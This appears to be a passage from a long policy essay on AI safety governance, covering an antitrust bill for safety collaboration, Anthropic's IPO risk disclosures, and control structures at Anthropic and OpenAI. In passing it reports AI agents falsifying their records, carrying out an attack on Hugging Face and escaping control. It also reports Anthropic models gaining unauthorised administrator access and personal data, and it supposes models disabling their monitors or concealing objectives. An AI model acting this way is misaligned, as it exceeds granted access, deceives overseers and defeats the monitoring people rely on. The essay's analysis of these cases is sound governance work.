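The statement covers incident reports, threat signatures, alerts and similar technical information, according to Alston & Bird. It also covers defensive measures. If Hugging Face had sent other companies the network addresses behind the July attack, it would have been sharing this kind of information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) noted that the agencies contrasted such information with prices, output and business plans because competitors can use those to collude.

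The 2014 statement remained in place after the general guidelines were withdrawn, but it only partly covers AI safety. Suppose OpenAI wanted to warn Anthropic that OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their records. The warning would not clearly count as a cyber threat report, because the fault was in OpenAI's own product and no outsider had attacked the company. The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a similar point about jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. The agencies could fix this with a short addition to the statement, since such warnings are also technical.

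According to Mondaq, discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation come closer to raising competition concerns because they may affect output and strategy. An updated statement could cover them only by abandoning the distinction that made the 2014 statement uncontroversial.

The agencies' 2014 assurance still left companies open to lawsuits from private plaintiffs and from states under their own laws. Twenty months later, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat information. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what companies could legally do, but it made them much more certain of it.

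### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, modelled on the 2015 law, on 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. They presented it mainly as a defence against China. The headline of *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, refers to Chinese espionage, and the press has described the bill as an exemption for sharing information. The bill's text goes well beyond both descriptions.

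It applies to any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term from the 2015 law that includes companies and other private organisations. A start-up or an outside evaluator such as METR could therefore take part. They must be dealing with the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
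- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI itself
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these results
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

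The fourth and fifth items describe loss of control and recursive self-improvement, two central parts of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The bill doesn't mention extinction or require a company to prove that a disaster is probable. By passing it, Congress would be deciding that these dangers justify some loss of competition. The Supreme Court left that choice to Congress in the engineers' case.

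Section 3 protects companies when they exchange information about a covered risk, or help one another with staff, software and computing equipment. It also protects agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. Before starting a joint delay, companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that identifies the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for permission, and the public cannot obtain the notice through a records request.

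Any company that receives information or help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and must then show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of the conduct. Executives may therefore have to hand over their messages and testify before they learn whether the exemption applies.

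The bill states that its information-sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but it does not repeat that list in its exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. Those agreements also need not concern the companies' own models. Large cloud providers might therefore claim protection for jointly refusing to run a small rival's model that they considered unsafe, which would normally be a boycott. They would still have to prove that safety was essentially their only purpose. Congress could close this gap by applying the list to both exemptions.

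Section 4 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop the conduct. The court can do so even if the companies' motives are pure, if the government shows that their agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall. Chinese development of dangerous AI is one of those risks, so the government could argue that a joint pause helps China catch up. If the American lead is four to six months, as Meserole estimated, a three-month halt in training could use up at least half of it. But a three-month delay in release might protect the lead, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil. A judge would have to weigh the danger of one kind of AI development against that of another, which the judges in the engineers' case never had to do.

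*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists supporters as different as the America First Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Google is the only frontier developer on the list.

The U.S. House version has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee the day they introduced it. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August. The annual defence policy bill offered a quicker route, and Gold reported that senators had at one point earlier in 2026 secured a narrow exemption in it. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. No exemption appears to have become law. If the standalone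 bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats control both chambers.

### A warning and a three-month delay

If Anthropic found that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it might want to tell OpenAI and Google how to test for the same ability. Sharing this is probably lawful already, but a cautious lawyer might hesitate because the 2014 statement concerns attacks on computers. The bill would make it straightforward, because the danger is on its list and Anthropic would not need to notify the Justice Department. OpenAI could use the warning for safety testing, but not to help its sales staff plan for Anthropic's next product. Anthropic should leave out the model's launch date, which the testers don't need, and its cost, because the exemption does not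 cover exchanges of cost information.

Suppose that all three companies' newest models try to disable the software that monitors them, and the companies agree to delay the models' release for three months while they look for a fix. Today a court might hold that agreement illegal per se, and the 2014 statement would not help them. Under the bill, the companies could send their notice and begin the delay immediately. If subscribers sued, the companies could cite the test results and the repairs they had made, but their defence would be weaker if an email showed that one of them was behind schedule and wanted the time to catch up.

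A plaintiff could quote Amodei's phrase "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as evidence of a second purpose, which may make that defence harder. The companies could answer that protecting their position was a condition for agreeing, not the aim of the agreement. That seems right, since no company would join a pause that ruined it, but a court might disagree.

Just Security describes a more likely reason for a three-month delay. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models, and earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. A company might be willing to give officials 90 days, but not if its rivals gave only 30. The bill would let the companies agree on the longer period.

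A general promise to slow AI development would be harder to defend, because the notice must name a specific risk. Developers could name self-improvement as the risk and agree to limit the use of AI in AI research until they had better safeguards. The bill would therefore allow more than the "safety conversations" Amodei requested a waiver for, though it might not cover every limit on progress he had in mind.

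It also sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require the delay to be as short as possible. EU law requires restrictions to be indispensable, and an American exemption would not protect the companies from it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested allowing restrictions on output only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Adding an end date to the notice would be a simple improvement.

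### Four kinds of legal protection

Companies and officials often discuss exemptions and guidance as though they were interchangeable, but they bind different people:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs | Anyone who argues that the conduct falls outside it |
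| Guidance | The FTC and the Justice Department, jointly or separately | Nobody; it describes how they expect to enforce the law | Customers, rivals and states |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, about one company's or group's proposal | Nobody; it gives the department's present intentions | Customers, rivals, states and the FTC |
| Advisory opinion | The FTC, about one proposal | The FTC, as long as the company relies on it in good faith and the FTC has not withdrawn it | Customers, rivals, states and the Justice Department |

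Guidance has some value in private lawsuits because judges may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. But the agencies can withdraw it at any time, as they did with the general guidelines in 2024. Letters and opinions often take months, according to Just Security, which is too slow for a warning about a model that another company is about to release. They would better suit a permanent arrangement, such as a common auditor.

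Congress could also reduce companies' antitrust liability without granting a full exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already does this for qualifying joint research. Courts judge such research under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it does not cover a pause, though Felstead has suggested amending it to do so.

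### The Chamber of Commerce's survey

On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, a survey of antitrust experts on how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

The survey doesn't show how common each opinion is, because the Chamber quotes seven anonymous answers without giving the number of respondents or how many held each view. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, but its members include customers of AI companies as well as technology firms, so it isn't obvious which result would suit it. Respondents who wanted only guidance also had no natural choice, because one option was that no exemption was needed and the other combined "exemption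 or guidance".

One respondent thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI before harm occurred instead of relaxing antitrust law. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can amend their guidance.

The same respondent also objected to letting officials treat a gain in safety as offsetting a loss of competition. The respondent thought that the engineers' case might forbid this and that the agencies lacked the expertise anyway. If that is correct, guidance can clarify the law on sharing warnings but cannot legalize an agreement to slow down.

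## Selling shares in a company that warns of catastrophe

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two days after the Chamber of Commerce published its survey. SEC staff had to check whether Anthropic had told investors enough about its risks, which by its own account included a threat to humanity. The SEC did not have to settle whether developers may slow down together.

### What the law requires of a prospectus

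Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. In the prospectus, the main part of that statement, SEC rules require the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky" and to explain how each one affects the company or its shares. A warning that AI might kill everyone would therefore be incomplete unless the company also explained how that risk affects its business.

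In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court added that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter. For example, a small chance of losing a factory could be material for a company with only one factory but not for a company with fifty.

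Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers cannot recover more than the offer price. Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press, so the most it could owe those buyers is about $81 billion.

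Companies have more latitude with opinions. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" has not lied just because the safeguards fail, but it can mislead buyers by leaving out facts it knew that undercut the belief. A company also risks being sued if it warns that something might happen when it already has. The federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 on that theory, both over data problems. Anthropic would run the same risk if it wrote only that Claude might break into real organisations' systems, because Claude has already done so.

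### What SEC staff check

SEC staff can ask for clearer or fuller statements, but they do not approve the investment, and it is illegal to tell buyers otherwise.

American regulators have sometimes gone beyond requiring disclosure. In 1980 Massachusetts officials barred the state's residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because they thought it too risky. Congress took that power away from the states in 1996 for shares listed on the main exchanges. But Massachusetts was protecting potential investors, and no American securities regulator has had the job of deciding whether a company's product is safe for the world.

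Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, so SEC staff had nearly five months to review it before the public filing of 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the SEC also requires a company to publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. SEC staff normally release their letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, which for Anthropic means around mid-December at the earliest. Readers can then see whether SEC staff asked about catastrophe and which warnings Anthropic changed in response.

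### Can extinction be a risk to an investment?

Securities lawyers had been considering this since at least February. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, noted that companies disclose risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and asked who could sue after human extinction. She also thought it would be strange for a company to tell investors that AI could transform the world for the better without adding that AI could also end the world. In existing filings, she found companies warning that controversial uses of AI might damage their reputations.

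State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) called extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Lawyers might argue either way. Someone who buys one share for $83 loses $83 if Anthropic goes bankrupt, and also if everyone dies. A 10 percent chance of bankruptcy and a 10 percent chance of extinction each carry the same expected loss of $8.30. Securities law measures harm by the value of the shares, so it cannot treat the deaths of eight billion people as worse than an ordinary business failure.

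That is still a total loss, and any investor would want to know about a 10 percent chance of one. Investors also don't have to wait for the catastrophe to sue, so who could sue afterward matters less than it seems. Suppose a leaked memo revealed that safety staff had told the directors a new model could escape their control, and the shares fell 40 percent the next morning. People who had bought the shares could sue over that loss. They would probably also be alive to sue after most of the lesser disasters that AI might cause.

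Investors also have reason to care because managers' beliefs about extinction affect how they run the company. An executive who believes there is a 10 percent chance that the product will kill everyone might refuse to sell it, even at enormous cost to shareholders. A reasonable investor would want to know about that belief whether or not it is correct. For these reasons the risk belongs in a prospectus, and the SEC can require its disclosure without taking a position on how likely extinction is.

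### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in the public filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. It also wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could, through misalignment or attempts to preserve themselves, "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026) quotes the passages at length in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

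The more specific warnings concern Anthropic's own use of Claude, which writes much of the company's code and performs a growing share of its research, including safety research. If Claude were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce faults into later models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects such faults to be "difficult to detect or remediate". Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline".

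This is close to how safety researchers describe loss of control, which is striking in a document written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained access to outside systems without permission. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic said one model had used a password it found to become an administrator, collected more passwords and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic repeated its conclusion that the models had no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

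Anthropic warned that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could fully cover a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and the company can lose only what it owns, so the victims would bear most of the cost.

The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of danger or candour. Reporters made much of the length of Anthropic's, which take up 93 of 335 pages. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with 38 pages for SpaceX. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, but those of Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that nobody expects to threaten humanity, run to 50,400. Lawyers have good reason to add warnings, because a buyer who was warned has a weaker case if they sue.

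### The filing and the staff

State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, not as its staff do. Much of the filing fits that prediction. Anthropic warns that capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures, and it lists the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Press accounts of the filing do not quote any probability like Hubinger's, or any admission like his that there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

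The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mills calls the same warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Both can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what the head of alignment science wrote on X.

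The rule requires some of the translation, since a company must explain how each risk affects its business. Anthropic also did not have to adopt one employee's estimate as its own. The phrase "within our organization" helps its lawyers because a buyer could hardly complain later that the company had hidden its staff's fears, especially when Hubinger's post was already public. But if the directors believe a figure like Hubinger's, the filing gives investors a much vaguer picture than the one they use to make decisions. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability at between 10 and 25 percent.

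State of AI said that plain language would give opponents a signed document conceding that Anthropic's main product may be catastrophically dangerous. It suspected that vague language might be worse, because a serving head of alignment science would then be publicly contradicting the filing. A victim suing Anthropic could use a plainly worded filing to prove that the company foresaw the harm, though the same wording would protect it in a lawsuit by shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers had to write for both kinds of plaintiff, which may explain why the passages are alarming but never precise.

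City AM reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, gave commercial pressure as one reason developers carry on despite the danger. Anthropic acknowledged a similar pressure in the filing, saying that its success depends on having the best frontier models and that this could conflict with safety.

It also told investors that safety might cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning, from a draft that Reuters saw in September, that Anthropic's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

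It is less clear how much Anthropic would give up. By thezvi's reading, the filing commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators but treats any other pacing as something the whole industry must do together. He adds that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the development its own safety staff fear most. However, Amodei disclosed 11 days after the listing that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A company can apparently pause for a few weeks without much damage to its business, but that is weak evidence about whether it would pause for a year.

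### What the share price can't measure

Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day. They fell below it within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it. The share price does not measure humanity's chance of survival, which is unlikely to have improved by nearly half in little more than a week.

The share price can't measure the risk of extinction, because extinction would make every investment worthless. Suppose $100 of Anthropic shares will be worth $150 in ten years if people survive, and $100 of government bonds will be worth $130. With no risk of extinction, the shares are about 15 percent ahead. A 10 percent risk lowers the average results to $135 and $117, but the shares are still about 15 percent ahead because, as thezvi puts it, if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".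 An investor who accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has no financial reason to sell Anthropic and buy bonds.

Such an investor might sell everything and spend the money while there is time, which would lower the price of nearly all investments, not Anthropic shares in particular. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates are therefore a better indicator of such fears, since people who expect to die soon will lend only at higher rates. A 10 percent risk over a decade is a little over 1 percent a year, so lenders who believed in it would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest. But people who expect AI to make them rich also save less, which raises rates too, so an observer could not infer from high rates alone which outcome people expect.

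News about AI can even move the share price and the danger in the same direction. If a new Claude model turned out to be far better at AI research than anyone expected, Anthropic's likely profits would rise, and people who fear recursive self-improvement would become more concerned. The price can still reflect the chance of smaller disasters that leave markets open, such as an accident that brings ruinous lawsuits or a ban on Anthropic's products.

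Officials who oversee the whole financial system have focused on dangers of that smaller kind. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined flawed models in lending and insurance, correlated trading, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. Its example closest to misalignment was a trading model that learns that market stress is profitable and acts to cause it. That October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, focused on monitoring the use of AI in finance and the industry's dependence on a few suppliers. Neither report treats a general loss of control over AI as a threat to financial stability, and both came out before the incidents of summer 2026.

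### Who could stop Anthropic

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while conceding that capability could outpace safety. He called this "a governance issue". If neither the SEC nor the share price will restrain Anthropic, it matters who within the company has the power to do so.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law allows to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its actions, and its mission. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who believed Claude endangered their life would need to buy about 24,000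 shares at the offer price, or join with other shareholders, before they could sue.

The company divides power through five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together | Yes |
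| E | Employees | Special matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders normally choose the other three through their single share. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they generally will not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

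This protects Anthropic from one kind of pressure. If the company held back a dangerous model and its profits collapsed, unhappy fund managers could sell their shares, which would hurt the founders and employees who own stock, but they could not replace the board or force a release.

The trust has less power than its reputation suggests. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To dismiss Amodei, they would have to act through the directors they choose. It is unclear who would make the final decision if a model looked dangerous the night before its release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had seen no explicit rule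 in the prospectus leaving such a decision to the board.

A vacancy can also weaken the trust. In early October, before the public filing, the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. The trust had therefore lost the majority that in principle allowed it to outvote him.

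The trust's members are distinguished, but they aren't specialists in AI safety. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. The trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body rather than a safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, but the trustees would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them when a model had become dangerous.

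By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, so outsiders could not check every way someone might change or dissolve it. However, the employees' votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to those with less financial interest in the share price. Employees like Hubinger might well side with the trust in a dispute over safety.

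The founders are harder to check. Their voting share lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Each held roughly 240 million ordinary shares in September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. They keep control however much they give away, so the public has to trust their judgement as well as their generosity. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares, so a split over a dangerous model could leave the decision to ordinary investors.

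Voting rights also cannot protect Anthropic from its rivals or its spending commitments. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Amazon and Google get no ordinary votes from their Class N shares, but Anthropic would owe them the money even during a long pause, and that obligation may restrain its directors more than any shareholder could.

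### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI's experience shows that a legal power can be of little use in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review concluded that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety, but an Anthropic board that dismissed a popular chief executive over a dangerous model might face a similar revolt.

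A year later, OpenAI was planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit incorporated there, as OpenAI is, is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Both could intervene because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic never was one, so they had no comparable grounds to intervene there.

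In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and not shareholders' profits. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' profits.

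A safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can require precautions and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI also agreed to meet regularly with California's officials, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major corporate changes. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. A public official can therefore sue OpenAI over these promises, whereas the only people outside Anthropic who can sue it over its mission are those who own enough shares.

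The attorneys general made no finding about how likely a catastrophe is, and did not need one, because they were holding OpenAI to the commitment to safety in its own stated purpose. Their conditions still come closer to restraining a dangerous model than anything American competition or securities officials have done.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Later testimony is partial evidence against his claim. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance. He also said the committee's questions had delayed other models.

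The Hugging Face attack gives less reason for confidence in the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The committee oversees development as well as release, but its power to halt releases would not have stopped most of the agents, because they ran a model that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. Without staff, its members would depend on the company to tell them about things like the agents' message board.

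Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decisions about release, and the committee can step in afterwards. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who attends the business's board meetings without a vote. As a former head of alignment at OpenAI, he brings the nonprofit's board a kind of expertise that Anthropic's trust lacks.

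OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the business's directors. The notice would give the attorney general time to ask a judge to intervene, but not the power to veto the change.
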